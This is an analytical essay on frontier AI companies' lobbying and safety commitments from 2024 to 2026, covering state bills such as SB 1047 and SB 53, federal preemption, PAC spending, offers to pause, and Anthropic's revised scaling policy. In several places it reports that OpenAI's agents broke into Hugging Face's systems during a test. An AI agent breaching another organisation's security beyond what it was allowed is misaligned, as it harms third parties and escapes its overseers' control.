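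One of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, blamed the veto on the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry". Newsom had heard from opponents, including eight members of Congress who urged a veto, Fortune (2024) reported. He had also publicly warned against overregulation in May. But he did not adopt OpenAI's main argument, since by Wiener's account Newsom agreed that California had a role in managing AI's risks. Newsom then convened a working group to develop a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

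### The five questions

The third question, how likely the rule was to pass, has the same answer for every company. By late August the bill was close to the governor's desk and nobody knew what he would do, so a company that took a public position ran a real risk of getting what it asked for. That makes these letters better evidence of what the companies would accept than anything the chief executives told the Senate in 2023.

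| Company | Would the bill bind it? | Cost after gains | Specific text? | Did lobbying match its leader's words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for its next large models | Modest, as it had already promised the tests | Yes, but few details | Poorly |
| Anthropic | Yes, likewise | Low, as it already had a safety plan | Yes, clause by clause | Partly |
| Google | Yes, likewise | Modest, as it already had a safety plan | Yes, the June draft | Hard to say |
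| Meta | Yes, likewise | High, because it publishes weights | Yes, the June draft | Yes |
| xAI | Probably | Uncertain | Yes, in a brief post | Yes |

Anthropic's favourable verdict on SB 1047 is weaker evidence of its willingness to accept binding obligations because complying would have been a small burden for it. Amodei wrote that some companies had no safety plan and others were vague about theirs, and the bill would have made those rivals catch up. He had both commercial and safety reasons to welcome that. The charge of regulatory capture does not fit well, though, because the bill exempted small developers and its main burden would have fallen on Anthropic's largest competitors.

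Musk seems to have accepted a larger burden than Anthropic did by supporting the bill, since xAI had promised a safety framework only in May 2024 and had more left to do to comply. However, he asked for no amendments and sent legislators no detailed analysis, and the bill would also have burdened OpenAI, a rival he was suing.

Google's letter on SB 1047 came from policy staff, so it is evidence of the company's position but only weak evidence of the views of Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement the year before. Meta's opposition was consistent with what Zuckerberg had said, since he had never claimed that AI might cause a catastrophe.

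## Federal preemption and the state laws on frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators in California and elsewhere kept writing AI bills, and in 2025 the largest developers asked the federal government to stop them. The developers usually argued that federal preemption would fix a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules. That argument supports having one national rule much better than it supports having none, and companies did not always make clear which they wanted.

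### What four companies told the White House

In February 2025 the Trump administration invited proposals for a national AI Action Plan and received more than 8,000, according to *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

OpenAI proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership in which participating developers would share what they knew about AI's risks and capabilities with the Commerce Department in return for liability protections, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security (Lehane, 2025). Lehane, then the company's vice president of global affairs, gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules. That bill was already dead, so he was asking for protection from whatever might replace it. He conceded in a footnote that only Congress could grant this protection.

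Under this plan, a company would have cooperated voluntarily instead of having duties that a court could enforce, though it would presumably have lost its protection if it stopped cooperating. Lehane cited 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year, but his count included AI bills on every subject, while the preemption he described concerned frontier security. He also argued that state laws help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. That is probably true, but it is just as true of federal laws, including the licensing scheme Altman had proposed two years earlier.

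Google asked the administration to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Its full submission called for federal legislation to do this, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Such a law could impose duties of its own or only override state laws. Google also warned against compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets and against making developers responsible for their customers' misuse.

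Meta used most of its submission to defend open-weight models, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. It also complained that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*.

Anthropic (2025) did not mention state laws. It asked the government to build the capacity to test powerful models, and added that developers "like Anthropic" should have to test for critical national security risks if evidence of those risks emerged. Platformer, whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, wrote that the company had put its safety concerns in the language of national security to make them easier to accept. Anthropic might have been silent on preemption out of tact towards an administration that disliked regulation, but it did not ask for the protection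 from state laws that its rivals wanted.

### The ten-year moratorium

In spring 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The bill contained no federal safety rules for frontier developers during the ban.

Under the Senate's version, states could have lost access to $42 billion of federal broadband funding unless they agreed not to enforce their AI laws, according to the bill's opponents in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. A state might therefore have had to choose between that funding and enforcing a safety law for frontier models.

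Amodei argued against the proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation in a New York Times essay on 5 June. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he called the motives behind it "understandable", since a patchwork of laws could be a burden, but thought it would prevent state legislators from acting without providing any national plan. LeadingAge Ohio's *Anthropic CEO Says Proposed 10-year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) quotes him as writing that this would be "the worst of both worlds". He wanted the White House and Congress to write a federal transparency standard instead, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025).

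Publishing this essay put Amodei at odds with two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, who supported the moratorium. The standard he proposed instead was a much lighter burden on his company. Anthropic soon published a transparency framework that legislators at any level of government could adopt. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, placed it among the two with the lightest requirements and found that it was the only one without security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft.

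Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The deal collapsed during an all-night session. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. In August, after the vote, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

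### The December order and the drafts that followed

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that revived some of the moratorium's methods. He declared a policy of seeking a "minimally burdensome" national standard and promised in the meantime to check the "most onerous and excessive" state laws, as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026). Because a president cannot cancel state laws by decree, the order created a task force to challenge them in court and allowed limits on federal funding to states with laws the administration considered onerous. Trump also directed officials to draft recommendations for Congress, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

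The White House published those recommendations on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. The 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would suspend the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people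 use AI and enforce general laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised the three-year preemption.

### What SB 53 kept from SB 1047

In California, Newsom signed Senator Wiener's second frontier AI bill, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing the first, SB 1047.

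SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a powerful new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and give it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers. It lets developers decide what their safety plans contain, as the table shows.

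| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No ban on release |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
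| Outside audits | Every year | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used outsiders |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Large cloud customers | Identity checks | No checks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| When penalties apply | After harm, or for an imminent risk | For any violation |

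In July 2025, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators but soon removed it, according to CSIS. None of the later state bills in CSIS's comparison revived the shutdown duty.

For the developer that skipped a promised hacking test on a model with $200 million of computing costs, SB 1047's final text would have let the attorney general seek up to $20 million, but only after harm or an imminent risk. SB 53 lets the state seek a penalty as soon as it learns that the developer broke its own published plan, but caps it at $1 million per violation. A frontier developer could easily pay that, so the threat of publicity probably matters more.

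### Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, before the final votes, and without the reservations it had expressed about SB 1047. It had good reason to support the bill, which requires honest safety plans without prescribing their contents and allows 15 days for incident reports, as Anthropic had asked California to do in July 2024. SB 53 leaves out the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had also proposed.

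The company acknowledged that the law would formalise what it already did. It also argued that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety work and disclosures, which would be a reason to accept a binding rule even if it changes nothing today. It asked for more than the bill contained, including more detail about safety tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. This was a modest change of position from 2024, when it had worried about giving a state agency too much discretion.

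In a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI instead asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The company had already made such an agreement and had just announced that it would sign the code.

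OpenAI's proposal to count signing the EU code or a federal agreement as compliance with California law was more reasonable for the EU code. The code's safety chapter has duties similar to SB 53's, and a regulator oversees it. A federal testing agreement is voluntary and need not require a company to publish a safety plan or protect whistleblowers. Under the proposal, a developer with such an agreement could have skipped a hacking test it had promised without breaking California law.

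Lehane did not name SB 53 or say that OpenAI opposed it, but Stanciuc describes it as a law that the company originally opposed. OpenAI eventually endorsed it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*, and now lists it among the laws it has supported. That listing is accurate if support can begin after a bill has passed, but it leaves out the period before passage, when OpenAI's support would have mattered most.

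Meta spent $518,000 lobbying on California tech bills in the spring of 2025, and in late August it launched a super PAC to back state candidates who favour AI innovation, as PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest 'Tens of Millions' to Combat State-Level AI Bills* reported. The lobbying figure covers several bills, so it does not show how hard Meta fought SB 53. A Meta spokesperson welcomed SB 53 after Newsom signed it, but the company's election spending suggests it did not want many more such laws.

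### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the US Senate was still debating the moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, the same month as Trump's order. The act resembles SB 53 but requires incident reports within 72 hours and, according to CSIS, lacks whistleblower protections. Legislators dropped an early version's requirement for outside evaluations after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

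Illinois's SB 315, which legislators approved in 2026, requires outside audits. OpenAI endorsed it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had summarised SB 1047's amendments for one of its sponsors, was pleasantly surprised by the endorsement, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. His reaction is notable because he has often criticised the industry. Audits give outsiders a chance to find broken promises, and California and New York had both retreated from requiring them, so OpenAI could plausibly have avoided this duty.

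Politico reports a less flattering motive. It says the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was failing, and that Lehane's backup plan was to get a "critical mass" of states to pass safety laws that the industry could live with. He counted California and New York as successes. CSIS likewise found that the states' strictest proposals failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

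### The money

Political spending on AI grew quickly after the moratorium failed. The largest committee, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

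Besides funding its own committee in California, Meta put "tens of millions" of dollars into the American Technology Excellence Project, which a Republican strategist and a Democratic consulting firm run on its behalf, according to *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount*. The project planned to support tech-friendly candidates from both parties in the 2026 midterms.

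Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger ones. Four months later, Lau and colleagues described a second group on that side, the Guardrails Alliance, which by their account no AI company backs.

| Committee | Known backers | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
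| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other investors | Over $100 million committed at launch | Lighter AI regulation; defeat of Bores |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | "Tens of millions" | Tech-friendly state candidates |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic | AI safeguards; no preemption without stronger federal rules |
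| Guardrails Alliance | Democratic organisers | At least $5 million raised, towards a goal of $15 million | A counterweight to Leading the Future; $250,000 spent for Bores |

Bores lost his primary in June 2026 to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher. Many things besides AI affect a crowded New York primary, so the defeat does not show that Leading the Future's money decided it. Other state legislators may still have seen it as a sign of what could happen to them if they sponsored such a bill.

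OpenAI counts the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, while its president, Brockman, helped to fund a campaign against the politician who wrote it. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, accused OpenAI and its co-founder of copying the cryptocurrency industry's approach to political spending. But Brockman gave his own money, and donors to a committee don't usually choose its targets. The available evidence supports a weaker claim, that OpenAI's president was willing to pay for a result that conflicted with the company's stated position.

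Meta's spending is easier to interpret because the money is the company's own and its aim matches Meta's public statements. Anthropic's $20 million is at least consistent with Amodei's essay against the moratorium, but it bought support for rules that Anthropic already largely follows, and the company could easily afford it.

### OpenAI's change of course

Lehane calls his state strategy "reverse federalism" because the states would act first instead of following a standard set by Washington. They would pass similar laws until those laws amount to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt.

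Lehane's description of the plan changed over the summer of 2026. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published on 15 July, he praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois but warned against "policy creep", meaning states adding requirements beyond those the laws shared. He also wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. In effect, the states' common rules would be both the minimum and the maximum that states could require.

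On 9 September OpenAI took a more demanding position. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that states should "raise the bar" until Congress acts and that harmonising rules "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813 would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency.
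- SB 1119 would require companion chatbots to check users' ages, assess risks to children, offer parental controls and undergo independent audits.
- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA, or equipment for making it, to follow federal screening standards.

The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* says that AB 1864 applies the screening standards to AI models, but Lehane's fuller description puts the duty on DNA suppliers. If he is right, only SB 1119 would place substantial new duties on OpenAI's own products, and he presented it as building on protections that ChatGPT already had for teenagers. SB 813 and AB 1405 mostly regulate the people who would check AI companies. Those bills matter because an audit requirement does little if a developer can hire a friendly auditor, but supporting the four bills burdens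 OpenAI less than their number suggests.

OpenAI also risked little by endorsing the bills when it did, because the legislature had already passed all four and OpenAI could influence only Newsom's signature. Lehane described them as still on their way to the governor, although Newsom had signed two of them the day before, according to Stanciuc.

Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and said that it reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. There is some support for his explanation. Between his two statements, on 20 July according to its technical report, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By September it wanted a law requiring companies to notify victims promptly when a model gets past another organisation's security without permission and reaches its protected systems. That law would have applied to OpenAI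 that summer, and a company interested only in public relations could have chosen a rule that drew less attention to its own failure. Reverse federalism itself cannot have come from the July events, however, since Politico described it in May.

In the same post, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. nomadsvagabonds had argued that a company sincerely seeking a national standard would campaign for a federal law with SB 53's main protections instead of only asking Washington to override the states. OpenAI was now doing much of this, about eighteen months after it had asked for preemption in return for voluntary cooperation.

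### Preemption with a standard and without one

A company that objects only to inconsistent rules should be willing to accept a single strict one, but one that wants no rules will also complain about inconsistency because that complaint is more respectable. The moratorium helps distinguish the two because it included no national rule, so Meta and Microsoft could not have supported it merely to replace fifty standards with one.

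Companies may have had other reasons to support the moratorium, which covered AI laws of every kind. A company might have wanted relief from rules on hiring software or chatbots without caring much about frontier safety. It might also have expected a federal law to follow, but that was optimistic because state laws were the main pressure on companies to accept one. With state enforcement frozen for ten years, opponents of regulation would have had little reason to bargain.

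The patchwork was also less troublesome for frontier developers than their lobbyists suggested. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will usually meet both New York's deadline and California's 15-day limit. CSIS found that all the frameworks it compared impose the same four basic duties: to write a safety plan, publish it, assess risks and take steps to reduce them. It also found that the frameworks differ on definitions and on which companies to cover, which can lead to significant legal fees. These differences are reasons to harmonise the laws, which reverse federalism attempted to do without preemption.

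The Obernolte–Trahan draft is a better test of willingness to accept a binding obligation. A developer that ignored a federal reporting duty for 30 days could be fined up to $30 million for one violation, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million. A company that supported the draft would accept more enforcement than California imposes in return for a uniform rule. In July Lehane called many of its provisions "worthy of support", which is encouraging but not an endorsement.

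The three-year freeze on state laws could still be a serious drawback. If the draft had been in force in July 2026, California might have been unable to adopt the notification rule that OpenAI itself wanted after the Hugging Face attack. Federal regulators might have acted instead, or Congress might have taken years to amend the law. A company can therefore support strict duties and still value the freeze because it protects the company from stricter ones later.

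On 10 June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks that included mandatory independent tests (Rozen 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal*). This is the most demanding condition any of the four companies attached to preemption. However, it lets Anthropic decide what counts as rigorous, and the company's own 2025 transparency framework would have set a low standard. Anthropic was now asking for considerably more, while preparing to list its shares and already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models.

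| Position on preemption | What the company would accept | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Block state laws, with no federal rule | Nothing | Meta and Microsoft, 2025 |
| Block state frontier rules in return for cooperation | Voluntary testing and information-sharing | OpenAI, March 2025 |
| Block them in return for federal duties | Audits, incident reports and fines | The Obernolte–Trahan draft, which OpenAI partly praised |
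| Keep state laws until Congress passes a strong one | State duties now and federal ones later | Anthropic, June 2026; OpenAI, September 2026 |

Google's 2025 request for federal legislation instead of a patchwork of state laws is compatible with the first three rows, though its objections to compulsory disclosure and to responsibility for misuse suggest that it wanted a light federal rule. OpenAI moved the most among the four, down the table, and most of that change happened while Congress had still passed no law, so agreeing to a federal duty did not yet mean having to obey one.

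## The superintelligence statement and the end of Anthropic's pause pledge

None of the state laws on frontier AI stops a company from training a more capable model. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, asked for a ban. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public support.

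The ban has no end date and would not affect existing products. The second condition means that even a system scientists agreed was safe would have to wait for public support, so passing laboratory tests would not be enough. The organisers did not specify who would judge the consensus or how anyone would recognise a forbidden project in advance. The second omission is serious because companies reach higher capabilities by training one model after another, and a regulator would have to decide which model in the series was the attempt at superintelligence.

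The signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among them and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 71,000 people have now signed. The organisers' polling found that 64% of respondents agreed with the text and 5% supported the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, though a campaign's own poll deserves some caution.

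The organisers publicised no signature from Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg, Musk or Mensch, and they would surely have done so had any of them signed. Three of the six had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which proposed no policy. The new statement called for a ban on superintelligence, which several of their companies say they are trying to build. An executive could fear superintelligence and still decline to sign, for example because a ban might not hold in China. The missing signatures are therefore better evidence of which policies these leaders would accept than of how much they fear superintelligence.

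### OpenAI's two regimes

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on 6 November, was the closest any frontier company came to replying. It did not mention the statement, but it also treated superintelligence as a separate problem from current AI.

OpenAI wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on most developers and almost all uses of AI about as capable as the systems of the time, and no "50-state patchwork". It expected ordinary regulation to achieve little if superintelligence arrived faster than society could adapt. In that case, it thought companies would probably need to work closely with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and wrote that research could inform a decision on whether "the whole field should slow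 development" as self-improving systems came closer.

OpenAI's red line also differed from that of the signatories, who wanted to ban *developing* superintelligent systems. OpenAI wrote that nobody should *deploy* them without being able to control them. Its rule would still let a company build and test one, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

OpenAI also did not indicate at what level of capability stricter rules should replace the light ones. In 2023 Altman had offered two examples of capabilities that should require a licence. The 2025 post included no such examples and no proposal for a licensing agency, although OpenAI judged that current systems were closer to 80% than 20% of the way to being an AI researcher. By that estimate the switch to stricter rules might be near, and the company was asking for few new rules in the meantime.

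### Offers to stop if everyone else stops

Over the following months, several leaders said they would welcome a slowdown if others joined it:

- In January 2026 the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, to imagine that all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. Would he advocate it? "I think so," he answered, in the exchange that New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces.
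- On another Davos panel, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* told Amodei that he could just slow down. He replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach, according to a machine transcript from the World Economic Forum. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" the two could work it out.
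- On 4 June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" provided that its leading competitors verifiably did the same. Lawfare quotes the passage.
- In July Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the leading labs could coordinate a "slowdown", according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.
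- Later that month, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He attached no condition about rivals, but he made no promise either.

Anthropic's offer is the most precise because it specifies both the condition (verified slowing by the others) and what the company would then do. However, the words "we expect" make it a forecast rather than a commitment.

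Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* also described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like everyone to slow down but none will go first. This description may be too kind or too harsh, depending on what the executives believe. Suppose that company A and one rival each choose whether to pause. The table gives invented rankings of the outcomes for A, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

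| Outcome | If A fears a catastrophe | If A does not |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 3 |
| A races while the rival pauses | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A pauses while the rival races | 1 | 1 |

Company A prefers a joint pause to a joint race but will not pause alone, whatever it believes about the danger, so it can truthfully say it wishes everyone would stop. Its beliefs affect its choice only once its rival has paused. A fearful company then pauses too, because a joint pause is its best outcome, while an unworried one keeps going unless somebody can force it to stop. Only the unworried company is in a prisoner's dilemma, since the fearful one is in an assurance game and needs only reliable proof that its rival has paused.

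While AI companies are racing each other, outsiders can't tell whether a company that offers to pause if its rivals do would keep its word. The offer also commits the company to almost nothing in practice as long as its rivals are unlikely to pause.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Antitrust law may be another obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back products can be breaking it. Lawfare asked whether labs could lawfully agree to pause at all. Altman wrote in September that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption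 to begin safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

A company commits itself further by helping to build that mechanism, since it would have to keep its word if the effort succeeded. Anthropic said its research institute would explore how a coordinated pause might work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). Critics noted the timing, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

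### How a safety policy became a promise to stop

Anthropic had once appeared to promise a pause whether or not its rivals joined in. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) describes the original design as a set of "if-then" commitments, which worked roughly like this:

1. The company names a dangerous capability in advance, such as knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons.
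2. It tests its models for that capability.
3. If a model has it, or if the company cannot rule it out, stricter safeguards apply.
4. If those safeguards are not ready, the company delays training or release until they are.

Step 4 made the policy a pause pledge. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3, which included software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says this was feasible at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's.

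Anthropic had already loosened some details before 2026. In the month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). The company called the revision minor. The title of a 2025 post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, suggests that critics were more concerned.

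### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. It had summarised its old promise in the policy's changelog as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It now promises to delay a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

The new promises depend on what competitors are doing, and Anthropic judges which situation applies.

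| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
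| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's list, but it follows from the others. A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic promises to wait when it is well ahead or when everyone else is being careful, but not when it is in a close race with a careless rival. The company thought such a race likely enough to prepare for, and it is the situation in which a pause would hurt the company most.

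Anthropic kept or added other duties. It says it will maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, so a model that helps a novice grow a pathogen would still have safeguards. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. If it justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must approve the report. In April, version 3.1 of the policy made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though the earlier policy mattered because it seemed to limit that freedom.

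### The reasons and the replies

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Second, governments had moved slowly and now favoured competitiveness over safety. Third, one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards planned for more capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

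The more general argument behind these reasons was that if careful developers stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it adopted the pledge. The company responds that it had hoped governments would step in by the time the hardest safeguards were due. It also says it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 weakly, but chose to admit the problem instead. That counts in its favour, because few outsiders would have noticed a weak definition.

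Critics objected that a promise to stop is useful only if it applies when competitors keep going. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, quoted in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, described the old policy as a pledge by Anthropic to stop building if its models' capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause.

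*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the same day by one of the people responsible for the change, disputed how firm the commitment had ever been. It noted that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. But it accepted that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A commenter quoted an earlier explanation of such policies, which promised to delay models "if needed" with no exception for reckless competitors, though a later passage raised the concern that only responsible companies would comply.

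Both sides have a point. The escape clause existed, but using it would have required Anthropic to announce that it was breaking its normal rule. Since February, the normal rule in a close race has been to continue development, and the company has to explain itself only in its regular reports.

### Similar exits at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google had written their own competitor clauses a year earlier. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

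Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework was looser. Google presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they would do little good if only one company adopted them, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did the same.

| Company | What a careless rival allows | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower requirements | Public announcement, no meaningful rise in overall risk, and better safeguards than the rival's |
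| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not adopting parts of the framework | Few |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No duty to delay in a close race | ASL-3 protections stay, and the board and trust must approve a case that rests on rivals' risks |

OpenAI's clause requires the most explanation when the company loosens its safeguards. No one outside the company can enforce any of these limits, and the pressure to lower safeguards would also affect a company's judgement of whether the limits had been met.

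### The price of keeping the pledge

In 2023 Anthropic gave up little by promising to stop at capabilities its models did not yet have. By January 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $9 billion, more than double the previous summer's, and it was about to raise money at a $350 billion valuation, according to Transformer. A pause of several months would by then have cost it billions of dollars, and it might have lost its position at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" when competitors were "blazing ahead".

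Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, so nobody knows whether it would have paused. The only penalty for withdrawing was embarrassment, which did not visibly hurt the company. Its reported valuation had nearly tripled by June. Even without the pledge, Anthropic delayed training its next model later that year, but it chose the timing and length of the delay itself.

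A law could have made the pledge harder to withdraw, but California's SB 53 would not have, because it lets developers rewrite their safety frameworks if they publish and explain the changes. Anthropic addresses that law in a separate compliance document, so the Responsible Scaling Policy remains what the company calls a voluntary framework.

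## Liability for misuse and mass harm

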